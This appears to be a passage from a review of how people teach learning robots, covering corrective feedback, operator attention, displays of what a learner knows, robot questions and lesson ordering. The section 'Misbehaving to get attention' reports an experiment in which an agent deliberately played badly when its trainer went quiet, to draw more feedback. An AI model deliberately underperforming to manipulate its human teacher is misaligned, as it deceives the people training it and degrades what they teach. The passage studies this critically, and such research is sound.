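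Both rules treat each push separately, but a person who pushes the cup down and then back up slightly may be making one adjustment in two stages. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) describes a method that interprets such pushes together.

### When no correction counts as approval

What it means when an operator doesn't step in depends first on her instructions. In *BEE* (2026), the operator takes over when the robot is about to fail beyond recovery. In *ALOE* (2026), she interrupts unsafe behaviour, such as when the robot is about to drop a phone, and after other failures she shows it how to recover. Neither operator would step in while a robot took a slow, clumsy route, so treating the lack of intervention as approval would teach the robot to keep taking such routes.

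ICREATe, an earlier method from *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback* (Celemin and Kober, 2023), uses the teacher's silence more selectively. The teacher can switch at any time between taking over and giving praise or blame, and each response trains the same policy. If the robot can move in four directions and the teacher takes over and moves it up, the training target is 1 for up and 0 for the other three. Praise for moving up gives the same target. Blame for moving right gives 0 for right and 1 for the other three, so the teacher can reject an action without knowing the correct one.

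ICREATe counts a teacher's silence as praise only while it is signalling that it is unsure, and only after about 1.3 seconds. According to the reaction-time model the researchers used, 95% of responses would have arrived by then. The teacher can turn this rule off by indicating that she is busy or doesn't know the answer.

Fourteen people without a technical background used five versions to train a skier in a video game, for ten minutes each. Adding the silence rule to the version with the same signals improved the average score from −7,752 to −7,034 (closer to zero is better) and reduced the amount of feedback people gave by 11%. With so few people, differences of this size could be due to chance. One expert also used the method to train a real robot arm on four tasks, including intercepting a moving object, which took about 20 minutes. These trials show that the method can work on a robot,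 but not how well ordinary users would manage.

Whether people correct a mistake also depends on how the robot usually behaves. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people each supervise 64 attempts by a robot arm to put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without intervention, the robot would have succeeded in 75% of attempts for half the participants and 25% for the others. Some participants saw *legible* motion, which exaggerates the direction of the goal so that an observer can recognise it early. Others saw the arm take the shortest path or a misleading one. Participants believed the robot was learning from them, but it followed a script.

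The robot's competence clearly affected how many failures people let pass, but the direction is uncertain. The paper reports that people missed 11.3% of the less competent robot's failures and 2.8% of the more competent robot's. However, the less competent robot was heading for failure 48 times, so missing 11.3% of these would leave about five failures among some 21 uncorrected attempts, or roughly a quarter. The paper gives that share as 4.1%. The numbers fit much better if the labels "high" and "low" competence have been swapped. In that case, people missed more of the more competent robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted.

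Legible motion did not detectably change how accurately people decided whether to step in, though each combination of competence and motion had only ten participants. Wang and colleagues argue that missed corrections do more harm than unnecessary ones, because a missed correction can make a failure look like a success, while an unnecessary one still shows the robot the right hole.

### What supervisors of automatic systems find hard

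Human-factors researchers studied people who supervise machines long before the machines could learn from them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators of industrial plants and aircraft with tasks people do badly, such as watching for rare faults, and takes away the practice they need to deal with those faults. Three of her points are relevant to the HIL-SERL loop, but there is little evidence that they apply to teaching a robot.

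**Attention.** Bainbridge cited vigilance research that found even motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Teachers end up in this situation as a robot learns and makes fewer mistakes. Celemin and Kober write that teachers tend to get distracted once an agent performs well, but they didn't measure this. Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend, with people missing more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second. But the robot's failure rate stayed the same and participants corrected about half of all attempts, so the study didn't test how well people watch for rare mistakes.

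**Taking over.** Bainbridge noted that plant operators came in before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no such preparation. The reaction times in the feedback studies, mostly about a second or less, come from people who were already following the agent and only had to press a button. A designer can learn little from them about how long a bored operator needs to notice a jam, understand it and start steering. The one-second window in ReF-HIL therefore depends on an assumption about the operator's speed.

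Bainbridge also warned that manual skills deteriorate without use. Training in the robot studies lasts hours, which is probably too short for this to matter. It could matter in a warehouse where someone supervises trained robots for months and takes over only for the hardest cases. The robots' only examples of how to handle those cases would then be corrections from a supervisor who was out of practice. The experiments on robot training described here don't test this.

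### A budget for three hours

Suppose an operator intervenes every 40 seconds in the first hour, every 80 seconds in the second and every 160 seconds in the third, and each correction takes five seconds.

| Hour | Time between corrections | Corrections | Time spent steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 seconds | 90 | 7.5 minutes |
| 2 | 80 seconds | 45 | 3.8 minutes |
| 3 | 160 seconds | 22 or 23 | 1.9 minutes |

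Over three hours, the operator makes about 158 corrections, which take about 13 minutes of steering, and spends the rest of the time watching. This assumes that the correction rate drops at the end of each hour. If it falls smoothly from the start, the total is about 114 corrections.

The operator made fewer corrections in the last hour, and the robot may have made half as many mistakes as in the second. Or it may have made just as many, 45, and the tired operator caught only half. The log would look the same either way, because the number of corrections is the number of mistakes multiplied by the share she catches.

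At ten actions a second, the third hour contains almost 35,000 uncorrected actions. If she missed 22 mistakes lasting a second each, about 220 of those actions, or 0.6%, were wrong. This small share matters because it occurs in the situations the robot still gets wrong. In those situations, a learner that counts silence as approval would receive about as much evidence for the mistake as against it.

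The designer can tell whether the robot has improved by running trials without any help, scored by a reliable program or by someone other than the tired operator. To check the operator, the designer can have the robot make some harmless mistakes on purpose. If she catches 15 out of 20 of these and corrects 22 or 23 real mistakes, the robot probably made about 30 real ones, provided the planted ones are equally easy to notice. The designer should keep the planted mistakes out of the training data, along with the operator's silence around any she missed.

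## Showing the teacher what the agent has learned

An operator who has been correcting a robot arm has to decide what to teach it next. If she wrongly thinks it can free a jammed card by itself, she will move on too soon, and if she doesn't realise that it can, she will waste time on more corrections. Her mental model of the learner therefore affects what it learns, and a designer can improve that model by choosing what the learner shows her.

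### Good examples that miss the pupil's doubts

People misjudge human pupils too. In *When teaching breaks down* (Aboody, Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, 2018), 20 online workers learned that a machine lit up whenever blocks B and E were both on it, whatever other blocks were there. Each then made between 3 and 20 examples to teach someone who knew nothing about the machine. Ten learners studied each teacher's examples and predicted what the machine would do with each of the 31 possible combinations of five blocks.

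On average, the teachers gave 8.2 examples and rated their confidence that a learner would succeed as 6.05 out of 7. Only half of the 200 learners made one mistake or none. Some of the others understood that certain blocks mattered but chose the wrong ones. Others looked for a different kind of rule, such as one requiring the blocks to be a certain distance apart or to spell an English word.

The examples themselves were mostly good. The researchers gave them to a program that reasoned like the ideal pupil in Shafto and colleagues' theory. When the program was limited to simple rules, such as "B and E" or "B or E", it found the right rule for 15 of the 20 teachers. When it could also use rules that mixed "and" with "or", it found the right rule for only five.

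For example, a teacher might show that B alone does nothing, E alone does nothing, and the two together light the machine. These demonstrations also fit the rule "B together with either C or E". To exclude that rule, she would have to show B with C, and someone who already knows the answer may not think to do that. A pupil who believed the wrong rule would still predict 27 of the 31 combinations correctly, so a short quiz could easily miss the mistake.

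In a second experiment, learners first saw that similar machines responded to particular blocks, and then learned more from the same examples. This supports the explanation that the teachers had not allowed for all the possibilities a newcomer might consider.

These teachers never heard from their pupils, but conversation may not be enough to correct their misjudgments. Aboody and colleagues describe a study by Chi and colleagues in which university students tutored schoolchildren for up to two hours and still tended to overestimate what the children knew. However, *A hierarchical Bayesian model of adaptive teaching* reports that teachers adjust their examples in response to learners' feedback, and that learners give more feedback when the examples don't fit what they already know. Most learning algorithms can't give such feedback unless a designer adds a way to do so.

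### What people infer from watching

Without such feedback, a teacher has to judge the learner by its behaviour. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) first interviewed nine people as they watched a Q-learner find its way across a frozen lake in a simple game. They then questioned the 34 online workers who also suggested ways to help the cleaning robot and the robot arm. After each recording, the workers estimated how much of the task the robot had learned and described its goals, its knowledge, and how it made decisions and learned.

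The workers judged the robots' progress fairly well. Their estimates rose during training, and they noticed that the cleaning robot was ahead early on and the arm later, which matched the robots' actual rewards. Many also correctly said that the robots learned by trial and error or from positive and negative feedback.

They were less reliable about the robot's internal workings. The cleaning robot had only a table of action values, but one wrote that it "has learned what furniture is", and another that it had split the room into four quadrants. If someone moved a vase onto its usual route, the robot would drive into it. A teacher who thought the robot recognised vases would see no need for another lesson.

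The questions may have encouraged some of these beliefs. Asking what goals a robot has implies that it has some, and the interviewers also asked what was going on in the agent's "brain". Nobody in either study taught a robot, so the results can't show how often such beliefs lead to bad lessons.

Adults judge children in a similar way. *Does the public know what researchers know?* cites earlier studies in which adults estimated abilities they could observe directly, such as the words a child says, more accurately than those they couldn't, such as memory span. A display is therefore likely to help most if it shows what the learner's behaviour doesn't, such as what the learner can perceive or which cases it hasn't met.

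### Looking and pausing before acting

A robot can show what it is about to do by looking at an object before reaching for it, and it can show doubt by pausing. Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a value of 5.0 to picking up the bowl and 4.9 to picking up the spoon. It could look from one to the other for two seconds, which gives the teacher time to point to the right one. If the values were 5.0 and 1.0, it could act immediately. The teacher would know from the pauses which choices need her help.

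In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues cite several earlier robots that used facial expressions and body language to show the state of their learning and ask for feedback.

Teachers respond to a robot's gaze. The literature review in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) includes a 2014 experiment by Vollmer and colleagues in which a robot's gaze made it appear to be learning from demonstrations. People adapted their demonstrations to the gaze, although the robot learned nothing from them. This is good evidence that gaze influences teaching, but it can't show that the influence improves learning.

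A pause also shows only the uncertainty that the algorithm can measure. If early mistakes have left the spoon with a value of 5.0 and the bowl with 1.0, the robot will pick up the spoon without hesitating, even if that is the wrong choice. Teachers who have learned to rely on the pauses may be slower to notice the mistake.

### Charts that people try to change

Li and colleagues tested two more explicit displays. Over seven days, 51 people trained a TAMER agent to play Tetris, in which the player fits falling pieces together to complete and clear horizontal lines. They pressed one key for praise and another for blame, and could train as often as they liked. One group saw only the game. A second also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each move, and a third saw a chart of how many lines the agent had cleared in each game.

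| | No chart | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trainers | 16 | 19 | 16 |
| Training time, compared with no chart | 1 | 2.3 times | 3.2 times |
| Feedback, compared with no chart | 1 | 4.9 times | 2.7 times |
| Lines cleared per game after training | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

People who saw the performance chart or the uncertainty chart trained their agents for longer and gave more feedback. The charts' effect on the agents is uncertain. According to the paper's abstract, performance information improved the agents, but neither group's agents differed significantly from those trained without a chart (p = 0.267 for the performance chart and 0.24 for the uncertainty chart).

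The researchers explain the pattern with the saying "you get what you measure". People who saw uncertainty tried to reduce it, and people who saw the score tried to raise it. The way Li and colleagues calculated uncertainty makes this plausible. They compared the current board with the three most similar boards that had already received feedback, and combined the distances d₁, d₂ and d₃, from nearest to farthest:

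uncertainty = 0.55 × d₁ + 0.30 × d₂ + 0.15 × d₃

Suppose the distances are 2, 4 and 10. The uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 1.5 = 3.8. If the trainer presses either key, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0, so the three distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 1.2. Praising a terrible move lowers the bar on the chart as much as blaming it would. The chart showed where the trainer had given feedback, and pressing a key on unfamiliar boards was the quickest way to improve it.

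People who saw the uncertainty chart gave feedback on a wider variety of boards, including ones with a tall stack in the middle, which Li and colleagues think were of little use for learning. Those in this group who concentrated on fewer kinds of board trained better agents. This fits the explanation, but the researchers looked for this pattern after seeing the results.

The performance group may also have trained longer partly because their agents played well. A trainer who sees the bars rise as the agent clears more lines has a reason to come back, but may give up if the bars stay short.

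A designer who wants to show the agent's uncertainty could use a measure that falls only when the agent gets better at predicting the teacher's next responses, so the teacher couldn't lower it by pressing keys at random. The display could also leave out situations where the uncertainty doesn't affect what the agent should do.

### Misbehaving to get attention

A teacher may also pay more attention when an agent starts doing badly. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues tested whether an agent could get more feedback by deliberately playing worse when its trainer went quiet. They again used TAMER and Tetris, with university students as trainers.

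The agent kept a running estimate of how often its trainer responded, weighted toward recent moves. If she had responded to every piece and then missed one, the estimate fell from 100% to 20%. A second miss lowered it to 4%, and a single response then raised it to 81%. When the estimate was low, the agent was more likely to place the next piece in a poor position instead of the one it thought best.

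The reactive group had 30 trainers. Another 30 trainers had agents that misbehaved just as much, but in response to the feedback history of a trainer in the reactive group. This let the researchers separate the effect of bad play from the effect of bad play in response to the trainer's own lack of feedback. In a third group of 19 trainers, each agent always chose the move it estimated to be best.

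Across all trainers, misbehaviour did not significantly increase feedback. After training, the agents in both misbehaving groups played significantly worse than the well-behaved ones, even though the researchers switched off the misbehaviour for testing.

The researchers then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than ten lines, because deliberate mistakes are hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. Among these trainers, the reactive group gave more feedback than the group with well-behaved agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The restriction kept 16 of the 19 trainers with well-behaved agents but only 10 of the 30 in each group with misbehaving agents, partly because excluding one trainer also meant excluding the person matched to them. Those who trained a good agent despite its misbehaviour may have been unusually attentive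 to begin with. The researchers nevertheless present misbehaviour as a way to increase feedback, which is a stronger conclusion than these data support.

Knox and colleagues suggest two reasons why the agents learned less. An agent needs to tell the best move from the second best, but feedback on deliberate mistakes helps it tell mediocre moves from terrible ones. Trainers may also have become frustrated and given worse feedback. In either case, the researchers warn designers to consider whether more training is worth the trainer's effort.

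They also tested whether people teach differently when they don't know they are teaching. Of 57 trainers, 27 knew that the agent was learning from them, and the rest thought they were commenting on a recording. The two groups gave similar amounts of feedback, and their agents performed about equally well. A designer therefore has no obvious reason to hide from people that the agent is learning.

### Questions from the learner

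An agent that is unsure can ask the teacher a question. The question shows her what the agent doesn't know, and her answer becomes training data. But a question with two possible answers provides at most one bit of information on average, because the agent has to choose the question without knowing the answer.

Mirenzi and Admoni (2027), in *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, argue that a robot that learns only by asking questions wastes what the teacher knows. People don't expect pupils to learn only this way, and they see no reason to expect it of robots. Suppose a robot has 1,000 speed settings and needs to find the fastest safe one. It needs about ten questions if it asks about the middle of the remaining range each time. A teacher who knows the limit can instead give two examples, the fastest safe setting and the one just above it.

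However, two examples are enough only if the teacher can identify the limit and the robot already knows that every slower setting is safe. Questions help when she can recognise a safe speed but can't name the fastest one. They can also save her from giving examples the robot doesn't need. In one of the studies that Dallas and colleagues review, people who gave all their demonstrations before the robot started learning repeated themselves more and reported a higher mental workload than people whose robot learned during the teaching and asked for demonstrations. In another, by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot learned a better model and its users were more satisfied when it followed demonstrations with questions about which behaviour they preferred.

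These studies changed when and how the robot learned as well as whether it asked questions, so the questions may not explain all of the benefit. Answering also takes effort, which Dallas and colleagues count as a drawback of making a learner's needs visible. At 10 seconds each, 180 questions take half an hour, and during that time the teacher doesn't choose the order of the lesson. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the timing of human input affects learning more than its quantity does. A sensible rule is for the agent to ask only when it is unsure, a wrong choice would matter and the teacher isn't busy.

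A robot can also request examples without words. Dallas and colleagues describe an experiment by Hou and colleagues in which a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, showing its teachers where an example was missing. These teachers considered variety in their demonstrations more important than did people whose robot stayed put, and their robot performed better.

An agent can also show its progress through the questions it asks. According to Mirenzi and Admoni, a robot built by Habibian and colleagues chooses questions that reveal what it has already learned as well as what it still needs to know.

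### Statements of what the learner has understood

A learner can also correct its teacher's mental model directly. This is most useful when several people teach the same robot and none of them sees all the lessons. In Mirenzi and Admoni's example, one member of a household teaches a robot where the cutlery goes on Monday, and another corrects the position of the mug on Thursday. The first then teaches the mug's position again because nobody told her about the correction.

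The researchers call the gap between what the robot believes and what its teacher thinks it believes *drift*, and measure it in bits. Suppose 32 table settings were still possible when the first teacher left, and the second teacher reduced them to 8. The first teacher still has 32 in mind, so the drift is

log₂(32 / 8) = 2 bits

She now shows the robot a comparison that would rule out 16 of the 32 settings. In her model, this gives the robot one bit of information. But if the second teacher has already ruled out the same 16, the robot learns nothing from it.

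To prevent this, the robot starts her turn with an *understanding statement*. It shows her two table settings and marks the one it believes is better. If this lets her rule out those 16 settings herself, the drift falls to one bit and she can teach something new.

Mirenzi and Admoni compared two ways to choose the statement. In the first, the robot summarises its average belief, much of which the teacher may already know. In the second, called ToM-2, the robot keeps a record of what this teacher has taught and heard. It then picks the statement that fits its own beliefs and would most correct the teacher's picture of them. The name refers to second-order theory of mind, or reasoning about what someone else thinks you believe. In an example with two features, the tailored statement removed all 2 bits of drift, while the summary removed 0.68.

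They first tested this in simulation, with four artificial teachers taking turns. The number of rounds needed to learn the reward function well rose in proportion to its number of features. At the rates they report, a reward function with 20 features would take about:

| Who chooses the comparisons | Rounds |
|---|---|
| The robot, by asking questions | 32 |
| Teachers who get no statements | 22 |
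| Teachers who get tailored statements | 19 |
| Teachers who always know what the robot believes | 16 |

Summaries helped with 10 features, but with 20 or more they did no better than saying nothing.

They then ran an experiment with 101 online participants, who taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant took turns with an artificial co-teacher whose lessons were hidden, and taught eight rounds under each condition. When the robot gave a statement, participants had to restate it in their own words or answer "not sure" before they could continue.

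Tailored statements gave the robot a more accurate idea of the right arrangement than summaries or no statements did. The effects were small. The average advantage over no statements was 0.30 standard deviations of the differences between each participant's results in the two conditions. If those differences are normally distributed, about 62% of people would do better with tailored statements than with none, and 38% worse.

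The researchers also measured how much each participant's own lessons improved the robot's choices. On this measure, tailored statements were better than no statements but not clearly better than summaries. There is therefore stronger evidence that a learner should tell its teacher what it has understood than that it should tailor the message to the teacher.

To tailor a statement, the robot must also estimate what the teacher believes. It chooses statements as if she remembers her own lessons, updates her beliefs about the robot as the algorithm would, and takes in every statement. If she forgets a lesson, the robot may leave out what she needs to hear. A designer could add a simple list of recent lessons, including those taught by other people, which would help her even when the robot's estimate is wrong.

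### When a robot only seems to learn

A display can mislead a teacher. Dallas and colleagues propose a scale for describing this problem, based on how often a robot's learning is updated. The scale runs from never learning from the interaction, to learning once after the session, to learning at intervals during it, to learning continuously. They place each system on the scale twice, once for when it actually learns and once for when it appears to the teacher to learn.

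They applied the scale to 20 published papers and did not run a new experiment or simulation. They inferred what teachers perceived from how each system presented its updates, so the second rating is partly the reviewers' judgement. Their comparisons between levels often rest on three or four studies with different robots and tasks. The scale is more useful for finding mismatches than for showing that one level works best.

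The mismatch between apparent and actual learning was clearest in three studies where the robot did not learn at all. Its scripted movements, gaze and prompt reactions made it seem to adapt, and people responded by changing their demonstrations, exaggerating their actions and adjusting their timing. These changes had no effect on what the robot did later. Ho and colleagues' scripted cartoon dog misled its trainers in the same way.

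Conversely, a robot may update its policy after every step, but its teacher will notice only when the change is big enough to alter the robot's behaviour. Until then, she may repeat the lesson or decide that her feedback is useless. Telling her that the robot has recorded her correction, and that its behaviour may take several attempts to change, would prevent some of these reactions.

Good results can mislead teachers about their own methods. *Causal illusions in the classroom* reports six experiments in which people who often saw pupils do well wrongly concluded that a teaching technique was effective. The pupils were human, but the mistake doesn't seem to depend on that. Suppose a robot succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts after praise and in 8 of 10 attempts without it. Praise makes no difference, but a teacher who remembers the eight successes that followed it may think it does. A performance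 chart that shows only successes would encourage this mistake.

Rescues similarly make a robot look more competent than it is. Suppose nine out of ten attempts end with the card in its slot, but the operator had to free the arm in four of those nine. A chart of finished jobs shows 90%, although the arm completed only five attempts on its own. The display should count rescued attempts separately, because the operator needs to know how the arm will perform when she leaves.

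To check whether a display misleads teachers, a designer can ask them to predict what the robot will do in a few new situations, such as when a vase has moved, and then run the robot in those situations. If teachers who see the display are more confident than teachers who don't, but predict no better, the display is giving them a false picture of the robot.

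## Training the teacher and ordering the lessons

A teacher who knows what the robot has learned still has to decide what to show it next. Educational psychologists and machine learning theorists have both studied this choice, and their advice can conflict.

The psychologists recommend *scaffolding*. *The role of tutoring in problem solving* (Wood, Bruner and Ross, 1976) introduced the term to describe how a tutor helps a child build a wooden pyramid that the child couldn't build alone. *The Social and Technological Dimensions of Scaffolding and Related Theoretical Concepts* (Pea, 2004) describes it as temporary support in which the adult judges what the child can already do, helps with the rest, and stops once the child can manage alone. In practice, this often means starting with easy cases.

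Only part of this applies to machines. *Scaffolding Principles (by Bruner and his colleagues)* lists six things a tutor does, including simplifying the task, demonstrating it, keeping the child interested and controlling frustration. A program doesn't get bored or frustrated, so it needs easy cases only if they help its algorithm. *Fading distributed scaffolds* repeats a point from the original account, that the tutor also needs a "theory of the tutee", but people's theories about machines are often wrong.

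*Machine teaching* is the problem of finding the smallest set of examples that guarantees a learner will reach the right answer, given an exact description of that learner. Chuang and colleagues used this kind of calculation to work out how well an ideal teacher could train each of their dogs.

### A line of 100 objects

Suppose 100 objects stand in a row, from the hardest to the easiest to pick up with one hand. A robot has to learn which of them count as graspable. It starts with 101 possible dividing points between the graspable objects and the rest, including "all" and "none". The correct one is between objects 50 and 51. The robot keeps every dividing point that fits the examples so far.

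If the examples arrive in random order, the robot can't be certain until it has seen both object 50 and object 51, which takes 67 examples on average. Halving the range with questions, as with the 1,000 speed settings, takes at most seven questions. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two examples, showing that object 50 is not graspable and object 51 is.

A teacher who starts with the easy cases would show objects 1 and 100. These leave 99 possible dividing points, so they are nearly useless for this robot.

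### Why people start with the clearest cases

In *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011), 31 participants each sorted photographs of objects along a ruler by how graspable the objects were, and labelled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then taught a humanlike robot by holding up as few photographs as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but learned nothing.

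Twenty people began with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable and five somewhere else, but nobody started near the dividing point. Participants used about eight examples on average. Fourteen started with one graspable and one ungraspable object and generally worked inwards from the extremes, while another fourteen mostly moved along the line from one side to the other. The remaining three, all in the group allowed to talk freely, showed only graspable objects and explained to the robot why those objects were graspable.

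Khan and colleagues argue that starting with extreme examples and working inwards makes sense if the learner might be considering the wrong feature. The robot might also notice features such as colour and weight, and consider rules about one feature at a time. It would pick a random rule that fits the examples and use it until an example contradicts it.

Objects 50 and 51 are almost equally graspable, so very few rules about graspability can separate them. But they may differ a lot in colour, and any dividing point between their two colours also fits the examples. Nearly all the rules that fit are then about irrelevant features, and these rules are right only half the time. With objects 1 and 100, many more of the rules that fit are about graspability. Most of these put the dividing point in the wrong place, but they still do better than chance.

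Let w be the gap between the two examples in graspability, and c the total of their gaps on irrelevant features, all as fractions of the full range. If the examples are equally far from a dividing point in the middle, the robot's expected error is

error = (w × w/4 + c × 1/2) / (w + c)

Two objects chosen without regard to an irrelevant feature differ on it by a third of its range on average. With gaps of that size, the errors are:

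| Irrelevant features | Two objects beside the dividing point | Two objects from the ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 25% |
| 1 | 49% | 31% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 9 | 50% | 44% |

A single irrelevant feature is enough to reverse the advice. If two examples with different labels also differ on an irrelevant feature, the learner could use that feature to tell them apart. Such coincidences become rarer as the lesson continues, and an irrelevant feature separates four graspable objects from four ungraspable ones only about 3% of the time. The teacher can then concentrate on the exact dividing point. With nine irrelevant features, the best gap in graspability between the two objects in a pair falls from 87% of the range for the first pair to about 21% for the fourth.

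This explanation is plausible, but the researchers developed it after seeing the results. It predicts that people would start beside the dividing point if the objects had no irrelevant features, but Khan and colleagues left testing that prediction for later work. It also doesn't explain why 14 people moved along the line from one side to the other.

### The same lesson for different learners

Easy cases can also help a machine that learns by trial and error. In the nine-tile yard, a dog that moves at random from the start tile has a 1 in 36 chance of walking straight to the house. If its owner puts it on the top middle tile, the chance is 1 in 3. She can start it there, then move the starting point back one tile at a time as it learns. This is scaffolding in the original sense, because she simplifies the task and then gradually removes the help.

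A learner that infers the reward function from demonstrations gains little from one that begins on the tile beside the house. Almost any reward function that values the house predicts that the demonstrator will go in, so the learner finds out nothing about the garden. A walk from the start tile that avoids the flowerbeds is more informative, because a route through them would have been just as short.

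Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, calculate the order of lessons from the learner's current policy. At each stage, the teacher picks the demonstration with the highest value of

P(demonstration under the teacher's policy) / P(demonstration under the learner's policy)

Suppose the teacher would take a step 90% of the time. If the learner would also take it 90% of the time, the ratio is 1 and the lesson teaches little. If the learner would take it only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9. For a step that the teacher would take 20% of the time and the learner 10%, the ratio is only 2. The rule therefore favours steps that are obvious to the teacher but hard for the learner, and it drops a lesson once the learner has mastered it.

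The method sped up learning in simulated driving and navigation, but the teacher was a program that had access to the learner's policy. A person would have to estimate that policy by testing the robot. *Towards Understanding How Humans Teach Robots* (2011) reports that 44 people who taught a simulated robot a complex task differed considerably in how they tested it and organised their lessons. An algorithm that needs its examples in a particular order will therefore suit only some teachers.

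### Telling people which examples help

A designer can also explain to people what the learner needs. In the main experiment in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014), 160 online workers taught a virtual robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. In one version, each face had 16 features with two settings each, and was angry if its brows and mouth had the right settings.

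Four examples are enough to classify all 65,536 possible faces as angry or not. The teacher first shows two angry faces that have the same brows and mouth but differ in all 14 other features, which proves that none of those 14 matters. She then shows two faces that aren't angry, one with only the brows changed and one with only the mouth changed, which proves that both features matter.

Half the participants received step-by-step instructions for this method, and half were only encouraged to teach well.

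| | No advice | Step-by-step advice |
|---|---|---|
| People whose examples settled the answer | 17 of 80 | 41 of 80 |
| People who did so with no wasted examples | 1 of 80 | 17 of 80 |
| Faces classified correctly after the ideal number of examples | 39% | 82% |

The robot said "Not sure" whenever the remaining rules disagreed, so the 39% reflects uncertainty, not wrong answers. The advice also shortened the sessions. Sixteen people who taught without it said they had tested the robot as part of their strategy. Some gave an example only when the robot was unsure, which is sensible but slow.

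Of the 80 people who received advice, 57 reported no problems but only 17 followed it perfectly, so many evidently made mistakes without noticing. Those who reported trouble found it hard to restore one feature before changing the next. A button that returned the face to its previous state would remove this difficulty without further training.

Another 40 people received a rule of thumb, which was to make the angry faces as varied as possible and the other faces almost angry. This worked better than no advice but less well than the steps, partly because people didn't know how many examples to give.

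### Demonstrations where the choice is close

*Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) applied the same idea to routes. Participants chose where on a map a demonstration should start, and the software drew the best route from there. In one task, crossing dark ground used ten times as much battery as crossing light ground.

Suppose the robot doesn't know this ratio, D. From one starting point, the demonstrator can cross two dark tiles or go round over four light ones. She goes round, so D must be more than 2. From a second starting point, the detour is 18 light tiles and she still goes round, so D must be more than 9. From a third, the detour is 22 light tiles and she crosses the two dark ones, so D must be less than 11. The last two demonstrations place D between 9 and 11, and so serve the same purpose as objects 50 and 51.

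The researchers measured uncertainty as the share of possible reward functions that still fit the demonstrations, and had a program choose the demonstrations that reduced this share most. A learner given random starting points needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well in two of the tasks and eight times as many in the other two.

They then used this to advise people to start where the alternatives are also good options. Of the 40 people who received the advice, 17 chose an ideal set of demonstrations, compared with 5 of the 40 who didn't receive it. In the task with costly dark ground, the advice reduced the average uncertainty from 54% to 30%, still far above the program's 0.06%. In the results table, the difference is statistically significant only for this task, but the text gives a different task as the significant one. Some people chose the longest route or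 started very close to the goal.

Close choices are also the ones real demonstrators most often get wrong. In this experiment the software drew every route, so nobody could choose the wrong one. If people are Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, they will choose a route with a cost of 18 over one with a cost of 20 only 88% of the time. The other 12% of the time they cross the dark ground, and a robot that treats this choice as correct infers that D is less than 9. A robot that learns from people's own close choices has to allow for such errors, and the teacher should repeat the most important choices.

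### Which signals, and in which surroundings

A teacher may also choose what kind of feedback to give and where to teach. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated how much demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops narrow down a reward function. With five items of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one shows that a whole series of actions was at least as good as the alternatives. Comparisons narrowed it most when feedback was unlimited, because they can also rank bad routes against each other.

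Some uncertainty may remain however much feedback the teacher gives in one place. If no detour on the map is longer than six light tiles for each dark one, demonstrations there can show that D is more than 6 but not whether it is 7 or 50. The robot will behave well on that map but may fail on one with longer detours. A demonstration on a different map could reduce the uncertainty.

Larian and colleagues therefore have a program choose informative environments first, then choose informative feedback within them that takes little effort to give. With the same feedback budget, the resulting reward functions worked better in new environments than those learned from evenly spread feedback. The analysis treats feedback as error-free in the limit and barely covers the effort of real teachers. For a designer, the most useful conclusion is that adding a second training environment may help more than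 gathering more feedback in the first.

### Training people to give numerical rewards

Most of this advice concerns examples, but in *Training People to Reward Robots*, Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025) trained people to give rewards to a robot arm learning to move its gripper to a target. The screen showed the gripper's position as a dot and its next movement as an arrow, and participants set the reward with a slider. During training, a guided group also saw a bar showing the ideal reward.

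That ideal is not what most people would expect. With distances in millimetres, it is

reward = −0.01 × (distance from target² + size of movement²)

If the gripper is 50 mm from the target and moves 30 mm, the reward is −34, whether it moves towards the target or away. The learner doesn't need a higher reward for moving in the right direction because it predicts that being closer will bring better rewards later. People who use feedback to mark correct actions, as many did with the cartoon dogs, have to stop doing so.

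The training introduced one part of the formula at a time:

1. Equal distances earn equal rewards for equal movements towards the target.
2. The direction of the movement doesn't matter.
3. Greater distances earn lower rewards.
4. Larger movements earn lower rewards, even if they reach the target.
5. Participants practise on random combinations.

The tasks became harder, but the blue bar stayed until the final tests, so the training didn't withdraw its support gradually as scaffolding would.

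Ten people received this guidance and ten did the same exercises without the blue bar. Each person then gave eight rewards, the minimum the algorithm needed. After the training, the guided group's rewards had 83% less error than before, and the robot's path had 89% less. The unguided group showed no significant change, so practice alone apparently wasn't enough.

The transfer test used a task without training, in which the gripper had to reach a line instead of a point. Errors in the guided group's rewards fell by 64%. Errors in the robot's path fell by 70%, which the abstract presents as an improvement, but this change was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Sun and colleagues suggest that several policies earn the same total reward in this task, which makes the robot's path a less sensitive measure.

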